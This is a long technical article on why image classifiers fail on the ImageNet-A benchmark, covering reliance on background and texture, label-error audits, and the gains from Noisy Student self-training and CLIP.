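Cropping the photographs by hand removed between 18% and 31% of the errors made by the networks that the Tsinghua team tested. ResNet-50 still got 75% of the cropped photographs wrong, and EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 40% wrong. Even with the best of 324 crops chosen in hindsight, ResNet-50 failed on a third of ImageNet-A. Some of these photographs have wrong labels, but framing is clearly only part of the explanation.

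ImageNet-X suggests other possible causes, although it covers ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, not ImageNet-A. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 photographs with three typical ones of the same class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, lighting and a smaller object. For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues took the photographs where it was the main difference and divided a model's error rate on them by its overall error rate. Across about 2,200 models, the factors most associated with errors were an unusual texture, an unusual subtype of the class and an object partly hidden by something else. For each of these factors, one vision transformer's error rate was slightly more than twice its overall rate. Small size wasn't among the leading factors.

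Having several objects in one scene also seemed to cause errors, but this was the main difference in only 41 photographs, so the result is weak evidence about clutter. ImageNet has relatively few very small objects, which limits what we can infer from it about ImageNet-A.

The Tsinghua team built ImageNet-A-Plus to study errors that don't come from framing. They left out photographs with extremely small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They then trimmed the backgrounds until each object filled about as much of the picture as is normal for its class in ImageNet. Two human annotators got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600 photographs, and at least one of them was right on 92%. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the full set of 3,286. The gap is probably smaller on well-framed photographs in general, because the team had again selected photographs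 that ResNet-50 got wrong. Still, many of the remaining mistakes are hard to attribute to framing. ResNet-50 called a chameleon a lynx and a red fox a flamingo, even though the animals were a normal size in the picture.

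## Do the networks rely on background, colour and texture?

ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of a red fox as a flamingo. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many errors like this to the networks' reliance on background, colour and texture. Experiments on ordinary ImageNet photographs confirm that networks use the background, but researchers still disagree about texture. Training networks to ignore background or texture has barely raised their accuracy on ImageNet-A.

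### How a network learns to use a cue

Each ImageNet label applies to a whole photograph and doesn't indicate which part of it is the object. If most photographs labelled "shovel" contain snow, training strengthens the features that respond to snow as well as those that respond to the blade, because both help predict the label.

Suppose a toy classifier is trained to tell shovels from brooms, with equal numbers of each. In 60% of the photographs the object is clear, and its shape adds 3 points to the correct class's score. In the other 40% the object is too blurred or hidden to add anything. A classifier that uses only shape gets the clear photographs right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%.

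Now suppose there is snow in 90% of the shovel photographs and 10% of the broom photographs, whether or not the object is clear. The classifier learns to add 2 points to "shovel" when it detects snow and 2 points to "broom" when it doesn't. Shape still decides the clear photographs, because 3 is more than 2. Snow decides the unclear ones and is right 90% of the time, which raises accuracy to 60% + 36% = 96%. But if someone tests the classifier on shovels without snow, it calls every unclear one a broom:

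| Classifier | Training photographs | Shovels without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 80% | 80% |
| Shape and snow | 96% | 60% |

A filter that kept only this classifier's errors would collect photographs of shovels without snow and brooms in snow, all with the object hard to see. Each error would therefore have two causes, the classifier's reliance on snow and the difficulty of seeing the object. If the classifier stopped using snow, it would have to guess on these photographs and would still get half wrong.

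Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found real cues of this kind in ImageNet (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022). A network's score for "hummingbird" is a sum of contributions from many features, and the researchers looked for the combinations that vary most among the hummingbird training photographs. One combination responded to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of those photographs, and another 15% show part of one.

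Neuhaus and colleagues then searched the web for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds and show several that four ImageNet networks all classify as "hummingbird". Some of these pictures have bees on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class, so the feeder can override an object that is in the picture. A cue can evidently become this strong even if most of the class's training photographs don't contain it. They identified 322 suspicious features in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

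### The kinds of error in ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed the feeders among ResNet-50's errors. They describe these and other associations:

| What the photograph shows | What the network tends to answer |
|---|---|
| Many thin lines | harvestman |
| Thick vertical and horizontal bars | rocking chair |
| A shadow on the ground | sundial |
| Bicycles or circles | tricycle |
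| A keyboard or calculator | digital clock |
| A hummingbird feeder | hummingbird |
| Snow | shovel |
| A wooden surface | nail |
| Leafy branches | capuchin monkey |
| A dumpster | garbage truck |

In the first five rows, the network applies a label to anything with roughly the right pattern. In the others, it seems to have learned to identify a class by its usual surroundings. It can be very confident even when the parts that define a class are missing. For example, it labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

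Some of these errors are partly due to the test's limited set of classes. Networks often predict "limousine" when the picture contains a car or van, but ImageNet-A has no class for ordinary cars or vans. With the other 800 ImageNet classes excluded, "limousine" may be the closest remaining label for an object the network has recognised quite well.

A network labelled a dragonfly "banana", apparently because a nearby shovel was yellow. Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then classified it correctly.

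The errors on an American alligator are harder to attribute to a cue. As it swims, the network's prediction changes from frame to frame between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The water is in every frame, so an association between water and some other class can't explain these changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues found these patterns by looking at photographs and at heatmaps meant to show which regions contributed to an answer, but they didn't count how often each kind of error occurs. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, call the explanations from heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM correlational, because they show which regions are associated with an answer without establishing that those regions caused it. Establishing that requires changing the region and checking whether the answer changes.

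A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a region the network is responding to. If it highlights the yellow shovel, the cause could be the colour, a curved edge or the smooth surface. Recolouring a photograph is a better test because it changes the colour but not the shapes. But this test used a single photograph, and the crop experiments showed that ResNet-50 often gets a picture right when given enough attempts.

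### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how the background affects the way networks classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. They sorted some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, taken either from the same group as the object or from a random one.

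Pasting alone lowers accuracy a lot. ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs but only 82.3% of those with a background from the same group. With random backgrounds its accuracy fell to 76.3%, so the wrong kind of background explains only the last 6 points of the drop. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks in the study, this second drop ranged from 6 to 14 points.

These are averages over random backgrounds, and some combinations of object and background are much worse than others. When Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds for each object, they found at least one for 87.5% of the objects that made the network name the background's group instead of the object's. That figure is probably too high for an ordinary ResNet-50, because the networks in this test had trained only on the nine groups, which made them more dependent on backgrounds than ImageNet-trained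 networks.

The ImageNet-A filter is more like this search than a random swap. From 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, it kept those in which the combination of insect and scene led two networks to misclassify the image. A cue that lowers accuracy by only 6 points on average could therefore contribute to a large share of the errors in ImageNet-A, although we can't determine how large from the swap experiments.

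Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how unsuitable the background was. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing model and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the weights from which a network's last layer computes each class score. If $u_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, the distance is

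$$D_{ij} = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which is small when the network looks for similar features in both classes. They averaged this over ten networks after putting the distances on a common scale. For a hen, the nearest classes are other birds.

All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the distance between the object and the background's original class grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. CLIP showed the same decline, even though it learned from captions and scores 71% on ImageNet-A. A network can evidently be sensitive to the background and still classify most of ImageNet-A correctly.

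The backgrounds also contain information about the missing object. With the object removed, six of the networks still gave the original label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The image-editing model may have raised this figure a little by putting some objects back. Xiao and colleagues avoided such models because one might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the editing, which should have prevented at least the obvious cases.

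A vision transformer keeps separate features for each patch of a picture, so Bersch and colleagues could check which class each patch favoured. In some of the errors on pictures with swapped backgrounds, many patches favoured the correct class but the network's overall answer was wrong. Using the patches to choose again among the classes raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though they measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method.

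### Hiding the background

If the background causes many of the errors in ImageNet-A, hiding it should help. Formby and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, together with a second network that decides which parts of a picture to hide. For a picture $x$, the second network produces a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The classifier receives

$$x_{\text{masked}} = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot N$$

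where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $N$ is random noise with the same average and spread as the picture. Where $M$ is 0, the classifier gets only noise. They compared this with an ordinary ResNet-18 on three tests, including one with objects pasted onto scenes such as a beach, a forest or a city:

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Swapped backgrounds | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 57.23% | 1.98% |
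| Masking method, whole picture | 69.76% | 57.31% | 1.87% |
| Masking method, masked picture | 68.02% | 59.97% | 2.09% |

Masking raised accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds by 2.7 points. In one example, the ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion, and the masked version labelled it correctly. The gain on ImageNet-A was 0.11 points, or about eight photographs. Formby and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness to natural adversarial examples, but retraining the same network could easily change accuracy by that much.

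ImageNet-A's backgrounds may still cause errors. The second network learned from ImageNet's photographs what to hide, so it may hide a dragonfly in an unfamiliar scene and leave the scene visible. The masks also keep about half of the picture on average, and they don't make small objects larger. Cropping by hand avoids these problems, and it helped ResNet-50 much more than the masks did.

### Texture or shape?

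The best-known evidence about texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one thing and the texture of something else. ResNet-50 classified one of these, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant. Human participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose from 16 categories.

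Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet does little to make networks learn whole shapes, because the task doesn't require them. They cite a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and not how the patches are arranged. Its top five answers still included the correct class for 70% of ordinary photographs.

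Later researchers found several problems with this test. One is that the program spreads the elephant's skin over the whole picture, including the area around the cat, so a network that averages over the picture gets much more texture than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and found that the preference for shape rose consistently across 86 networks.

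Many of the images are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let convolutional networks choose from their full set of classes and found that they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Reporting only the balance between the two hides this low accuracy. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same "shape bias" as one that gets 80% and 20%.

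Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dropped the conflict and weakened one property at a time in 800 photographs. They removed colour by converting the pictures to grey, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

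| | Texture reduced | Colour removed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

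Their test has weaknesses. They found that the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, so the 79.5% doesn't show how ResNet-50 would do without any. Shuffling the squares creates straight edges between them that weren't in the training images, and these could also cause errors. Kim and colleagues object that the test doesn't fully account for fine texture. Most of the 800 photographs were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which makes them almost the opposite of ImageNet-A.

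The same limitation applies to colour. ResNet-50 can classify an object without colour when the object is easy to recognise, but a misleading colour could still determine the prediction when the object is small or partly hidden. The dragonfly next to the yellow shovel may be an example.

### Why didn't training against texture help?

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. Its preference for shape in their test rose from 22% to 81%. Yet this kind of training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.13 percentage points.

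An early version of the ImageNet-A paper reports a second attempt, in which Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes. Adding repainted pictures to the training data raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.31% to 2.09%, or about 60 more photographs classified correctly. A version trained only on repainted pictures correctly classified 65.87% of the ordinary test photographs, compared with 89.22% for the original. Researchers therefore usually train networks on both kinds of picture, so the networks may still use texture in photographs.

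If Burgert and colleagues are right, a simpler explanation is that the training removed a cue that wasn't causing most of the errors. Repainting changes surfaces but mostly preserves edges, so a network that identifies animals by the shape of an ear can still do so.

The rest of their table loosely fits this explanation. Modern training makes ResNet-50 much less sensitive to shuffling, and newer training recipes have also raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A. Shuffling affects CLIP almost exactly as it affects people, and CLIP does far better on ImageNet-A than either version of ResNet-50. But modern recipes change many things at once, and CLIP also had far more training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using shape differently.

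### Patterns that people don't notice

Networks can also respond to patterns too fine for people to notice, and adversarial attacks exploit this. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one to test whether such patterns also mislead networks on unaltered photographs.

The ordinary network is more accurate overall, but on 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs (4.28%) it was wrong and the adversarially trained one was right. Zhang and colleagues call these photographs "jammed". When they removed the finest detail from them, the ordinary network got 31.8% right. Some improvement was expected, because they had picked photographs that the network got wrong, and almost any change will correct a few narrow errors. The filter also made the network misclassify about 15% of the photographs that both networks had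 classified correctly, causing roughly 4,900 new errors compared with 680 corrections.

The misleading detail's effect depends on the exact picture. When Zhang and colleagues transferred it to other photographs, the network gave the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Framing also matters. After they trimmed 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 photographs were no longer jammed, but 873 others now were.

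Few of the errors in ImageNet-A are likely to come from jamming. Of the photographs jammed for either of two networks with different architectures, typically fewer than 15% are jammed for both, whereas networks of many designs misclassify ImageNet-A's photographs. The ten-crop filter would also have removed most errors that disappear when the framing shifts slightly, and adversarial training, which should correct jamming errors, didn't help on ImageNet-A.

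Small changes in the picture change the answer for both the swimming alligator and the jammed photographs. A slightly different view often corrects the answer on a jammed photograph, but the answer for the alligator changed from one wrong class to another.

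## How many of the labels are wrong?

Some of the errors attributed to background, colour and texture may be errors in the labels instead. If a photograph of a damselfly is labelled "dragonfly", the test marks every other answer wrong, including sensible ones. Audits of ImageNet-A so far suggest that roughly 5% to 15% of its labels are wrong. Errors at that rate limit how high a score can meaningfully go, but they are far too few to explain an accuracy of 2%.

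### Why a filter collects wrong labels

A filter that keeps a network's errors keeps mislabelled photographs along with hard ones. Mislabelled photographs also tend to remain when the network is tested on ten crops of each image. If a damselfly is labelled "dragonfly", the network may correctly identify it in all ten crops and be marked wrong every time. A correctly labelled photograph is removed as soon as one crop shows the object well enough for the network to classify it.

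Guo describes the effect with a formula:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool of photographs, and $\theta$ is the share among those that survive the filter. The filter keeps a share $f$ of all photographs and a share $c$ of the mislabelled ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and the filter keeps 25 of those and 75 of the others. Then $\pi$ is 5%, $c$ is 50%, $f$ is 10% and $\theta$ is 25%. The share of wrong labels rises whenever the filter removes a larger proportion of the correctly labelled photographs than of the mislabelled ones.

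To measure this, Guo needed photographs whose true contents were known. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators, using suggestions from AI models, drew a box around each prominent object and gave it one or more classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the photographs showed more than one class.

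Many of these errors come from how ImageNet was made. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowd workers saw a photograph with one proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was there, without seeing similar classes to choose from. As a result, the "tiger cat" class contains many tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class.

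Guo finds that 11.1% of the labels in the whole validation set are wrong, leaving out photographs the annotators were unsure about. Among the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, the figure is 28%. Across several hundred filters of varying strictness, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of photographs kept was halved. The share would have doubled if the filters had kept every mislabelled photograph.

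### Replaying ImageNet-A's rule

The validation photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes have fewer wrong labels than the rest, 6.5%, probably because the classes are easier to tell apart. When Guo ran the simplified version of ImageNet-A's filter on them, 2.3% survived and about 24% of the survivors had wrong labels. These approximate counts follow from Guo's percentages:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
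|---|---|---|
| All photographs of the 200 classes | 9,131 | 635 |
| Survivors, network chooses from 1,000 classes | 486 (5.3%) | 190 (30%) |
| Survivors, network chooses from 200 classes | 169 (1.9%) | 54 (8.5%) |

A mislabelled photograph was four to five times as likely to pass the actual rule (the last row) as a correctly labelled one. In the formula, 6.5% × 8.5% / 2.3% gives the 24%.

This is much less than the 60% Guo expected, based on the trend from the other filters, for one that keeps so few photographs. The difference comes from restricting the network to 200 answers, which removes correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs in similar proportions. For example, a photograph of a damselfly might have the label "dragonfly". "Damselfly" isn't among the 200 classes, so the network may well answer "dragonfly". That matches the wrong label, so the filter removes the photograph.

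The share of wrong labels also depended on the filter model. With the same rule, 14% of the images kept had wrong labels when AlexNet was the filter, and 57% did when it was BEiTv2-L, the strongest network Guo tried. A strong network makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its apparent mistakes are errors in the dataset. Rebuilding ImageNet-A with a current model would therefore create a much bigger labelling problem than Hendrycks and colleagues had in 2019.

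The rule also selected the intended kind of photograph. In the correctly labelled photographs it kept, the object typically covered 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all photographs of these classes.

The 24% is not an estimate for ImageNet-A itself. The replay didn't use a second, fine-tuned network or cap repeated confusions. It also started from photographs that crowd workers had already checked, while ImageNet-A's candidates had only the tags and labels that people gave them online. The most important difference is that nobody checked the photographs that passed the replay's filter by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues had far more usable dragonfly photographs than they needed, so for that class at least, the students could drop any with a doubtful label.

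### Checking the released photographs

Guo also audited ImageNet-A directly. A volunteer looked at 200 photographs, each with its label and a dictionary definition but without any model's answer, and answered "unclear" for 60 of them. The volunteer judged the label wrong for 14 of the other 140, or 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%.

To check the volunteer, the test included 30 ordinary ImageNet photographs, half of them with wrong labels. The volunteer never called a correct label wrong but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they judged. If they missed errors in ImageNet-A at the same rate, the true share of wrong labels is about 14% (10% / (1 − 0.29)), with an interval of 7% to 25%. This correction is rough because it is based on only 14 photographs.

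The 60 "unclear" answers are a bigger problem. The error rate among the 200 labels is 7% if all 60 of those labels are correct and 37% if all are wrong. The upper figure is hard to believe, because unclear photographs often just have a tiny or half-hidden object, which the filter selects for, and the students may have seen a larger version or other photographs from the same source. Still, the labels of unclear photographs could easily be wrong more often than the rest.

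Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the labels of a larger sample of 600 photographs. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it, which happened for 4.0% of the photographs. At least one model rejected the label for 15.8%. The 4.0% figure is probably much too low, because on ImageNet-A the pair caught only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer judged wrong, whereas on difficult ImageNet photographs they had found about two thirds of the wrong labels. They also flagged two ImageNet-A labels that the volunteer considered correct.

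It isn't clear who was right in each case, because the volunteer wasn't an expert either. The overlap may be low because the students had already removed the obvious errors, leaving look-alike species and barely visible objects. Whatever the reason, the models' performance on ImageNet poorly predicted their performance on ImageNet-A.

### Is 5.8% a lower bound?

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in ImageNet-A without having people check it. They looked only at photographs for which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 (an image-text model similar to CLIP), gave the same answer. If two very different models give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label is suspect.

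Sometimes the models are simply both wrong. To allow for this, Volkov and colleagues measured how often it happens on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, using their corrected labels. The shared answer was wrong for 2.57% of these. On ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 photographs, and their answer differed from the label for 14.80%. Attributing the excess to wrong labels gives

$$(14.80\% - 2.57\%) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

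which is 5.8% of the 7,500 photographs. Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound because the method can't find errors among the other 3,959 photographs, where the models disagreed, or where both models repeated a wrong label.

It is a lower bound only if the models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, when they agree. Volkov and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it, and ImageNet-A is about the worst place to make it, because its photographs mislead many different networks. The result is quite sensitive to this:

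| How often the shared answer is a real mistake on ImageNet-A | Estimated wrong labels | Share of ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| 2.57%, as on ImageNet | 433 | 5.8% |
| 5.14%, twice as often | 342 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 170 | 2.3% |
| 14.80% | 0 | 0% |

The models do seem to behave differently. They agreed on only 47% of ImageNet-A's photographs, compared with 64% to 78% on the five other test sets that Volkov and colleagues examined. If ImageNet-A is generally harder for the models, they are probably also wrong on the same photograph more often.

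Volkov and colleagues also describe the two models' error patterns as uncorrelated, citing Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. But that paper opens with a photograph that GPT-4o, SigLIP 2 and a third model all label "scuba diver", when the accepted labels are "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble". One photograph doesn't establish a correlation, but there is more systematic evidence for text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance, and that this is more common among accurate models.

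Scenes with several objects cause another problem. On the relabelled ImageNet photographs, a model is right if it names any of the objects in the boxes, but ImageNet-A accepts only one label per photograph. The students removed photographs that also showed an object from another of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. A photograph of a snake on a stone wall could stay, since "stone wall" is one of the 800 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A leaves out. If both models could choose from all 1,000 classes and answered "stone wall", the method would count the correct label "snake" as suspect. Taesiri and colleagues found that ImageNet-A's scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's, so this error should be more common in ImageNet-A.

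The 433 is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a minimum. It could be too high for the reasons above, or too low because more than half of the photographs contribute nothing to it. It falls within the volunteer's interval of 5% to 16%.

### Does ImageNet-A have more wrong labels than ImageNet?

Volkov and colleagues conclude that test sets derived from ImageNet "inherit and amplify" its labelling errors. ImageNet-A has the largest ratio of the six, 14.80 / 2.57 ≈ 5.8. But Guo finds no measurable increase, because 10% is close to ImageNet's overall 11.1%, and the 6.5% for the same 200 classes lies within the interval.

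The two percentages in the ratio measure different things. The 2.57% comes from scoring the models against corrected labels, so it counts only the models' mistakes on ImageNet. The 14.80% comes from scoring them against uncorrected labels, so it counts both model mistakes and labelling errors. Even if the models were equally reliable everywhere, the ratio would be above one for any test set with some wrong labels, including one with fewer wrong labels than ImageNet. A fairer comparison of wrong labels is between the estimated 5.8% and the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet itself, and it shows no amplification.

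The filter may still have done harm despite Guo's result, because the volunteer's interval also includes twice the 6.5%, and the corrected interval, 7% to 25%, starts just above 6.5%. The two estimates also come from different people applying somewhat different rules, which can noticeably change the result. ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same ImageNet validation photographs, found 15.7% of the labels wrong, while the newer relabelling found 11.1%. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the photographs.

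The filter probably collected mislabelled photographs, and the students then removed many of them. If 24% of the candidates were mislabelled, as in the replay, and 10% of the final set is mislabelled, the students only needed to be about three times as likely to keep a correctly labelled photograph as a mislabelled one. That seems easily achievable for people who had memorised the classes and, at least for dragonflies, rejected about 95% of the photographs they saw.

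### The highest meaningful score

A classifier's score on ImageNet-A depends on the wrong labels as well as on how well it recognises things:

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Here $e$ is the share of wrong labels, $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs, and $m$ is how often it happens to match a wrong label. A perfect classifier that never matches a wrong label scores $1-e$. That is 90% if the volunteer's estimate is right, and from 84% to 95% across the estimate's interval.

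The best classifier in Guo's study scored 91.5% on the 600 sampled photographs. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it must have given the same wrong answer for at least 15% of the mislabelled photographs, even if it made no mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. This is quite plausible, because people and networks tend to confuse the same things. Guo found that the best classifier gave the original label 50.8% of the time on 697 photographs from ImageNet-Hard that contain no object from any ImageNet class. ImageNet-A's short list of answers probably makes such matches more likely, as with the damselfly that can only be labelled "dragonfly".

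As a result, a lead of a point or two among scores around 90% means little until someone corrects the labels. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong. One classifier gets 96% of the correctly labelled photographs right and matches 30% of the wrong labels, so it scores 89.4%. Another gets 95% of the correctly labelled ones right and matches half of the wrong labels, so it scores 90.5% even though it is the worse classifier.

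Wrong labels make almost no difference to the scores of the least accurate networks. A network with 2% accuracy matches 150 of the 7,500 labels. On the most pessimistic reading of the volunteer's answers, 37% of the labels are wrong. If all 150 matches are on the 4,725 correctly labelled photographs, the network still recognises only 3.2% of them. Label errors alone could explain its score only if about 98% of the labels were wrong. CLIP's zero-shot answers match 71% of the labels, which would be very unlikely with 200 classes if most of the labels were wrong.

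## How did accuracy rise from 2% to over 90%?

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, using a large network that also learned from millions of photographs without human labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP's best version scores 77.2% without training on ImageNet's labels. In November 2026, the best of the 103 classifiers Guo tested reached 91.5% on a sample of ImageNet-A's photographs.

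| Network | Year | Training data | Input width in pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2015 | ImageNet-1K | 224 | 2.17% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2019 | ImageNet-1K | 800 | 49.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 2019 | ImageNet-1K and 300 million unlabelled photographs | 800 | 83.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 2021 | 400 million pictures with text | 336 | 77.2% |

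EfficientNet-L2, in the second row, got half of ImageNet-A right after training on the same photographs as ResNet-50, so more than half of the rise to 83.7% required no extra data. It has 480 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, and its input has almost 13 times as many pixels.

### Learning from photographs without labels

In self-training, a teacher network learns from labelled photographs and then predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled collection. A student network trains on both. Xie and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7 as the first teacher and the larger EfficientNet-L2 as the student. They then made the student the new teacher and repeated the process until they had trained three students.

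The unlabelled photographs came from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images whose labels the researchers ignored. They kept up to 130,000 photographs per class that a small ImageNet classifier had labelled with confidence above 0.3, and duplicated some in classes that had fewer. This produced 130 million training pictures, 81 million of them unique.

The student minimises the sum of two average losses:

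$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\tilde{y}_j, f(\tilde{x}_j))$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $f$ is the student, $x_i$ is a photograph with human label $y_i$, and $\tilde{x}_j$ is an unlabelled photograph to which the teacher assigned the probabilities $\tilde{y}_j$.

Xie and colleagues made the student's task harder by adding noise, so that the student would improve on its teacher instead of only copying it. They call the method Noisy Student. The teacher labels the clean photograph, and the student is trained to predict the same label from a distorted copy, with random parts of its network switched off. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this raised the accuracy of a smaller EfficientNet from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without the noise on the unlabelled photographs, it reached only 84.3%.

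Self-training raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7%, which means it classified about 2,560 more photographs correctly. The architecture, input size and human labels stayed the same, so this is unusually clear evidence that additional training photographs can help. In one photograph, the network without self-training mistook a dragonfly for a bullfrog, perhaps because of a dark lotus leaf on the water, while the self-trained network labelled it correctly.

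Ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose much less, from 85.5% to 88.4%. Self-training removed about a fifth of the errors on ImageNet and two thirds of those on ImageNet-A. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because above ResNet-50's level a small gain in ordinary accuracy usually comes with a large gain on ImageNet-A. The student's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-A was 95.2%, so for about 70% of the photographs it got wrong, the labelled class was among its next four predictions.

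The method did little against a strong perturbation attack. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 over ten steps, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%. A network can therefore classify most "natural adversarial examples" correctly and still get almost all artificial ones wrong.

Xie and colleagues also list 61.0% accuracy for a ResNeXt-101 that Facebook researchers trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels. Noisy Student did better with less than a tenth as many extra pictures, so accuracy can't depend only on the number of pictures. But the two networks differ in several other ways, including their architecture.

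### Learning from captions

Radford and colleagues wanted CLIP's training pictures to cover as many subjects as possible, so they searched the web for pictures whose text contained one of 500,000 words or phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. They collected 400 million pictures, each paired with its text.

One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. During training, CLIP receives 32,768 pairs at a time and has to work out which text belongs to which picture. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and text $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

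$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that CLIP also learns. This is the usual softmax, with texts in place of classes. A matching loss makes each text pick out its picture. Researchers call this contrastive training, because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a dragonfly." and picking the most similar. Suppose the only classes are dragonfly, bullfrog and banana, with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. This counts as zero-shot classification, but CLIP's training data probably included many photos of dragonflies with captions that name them.

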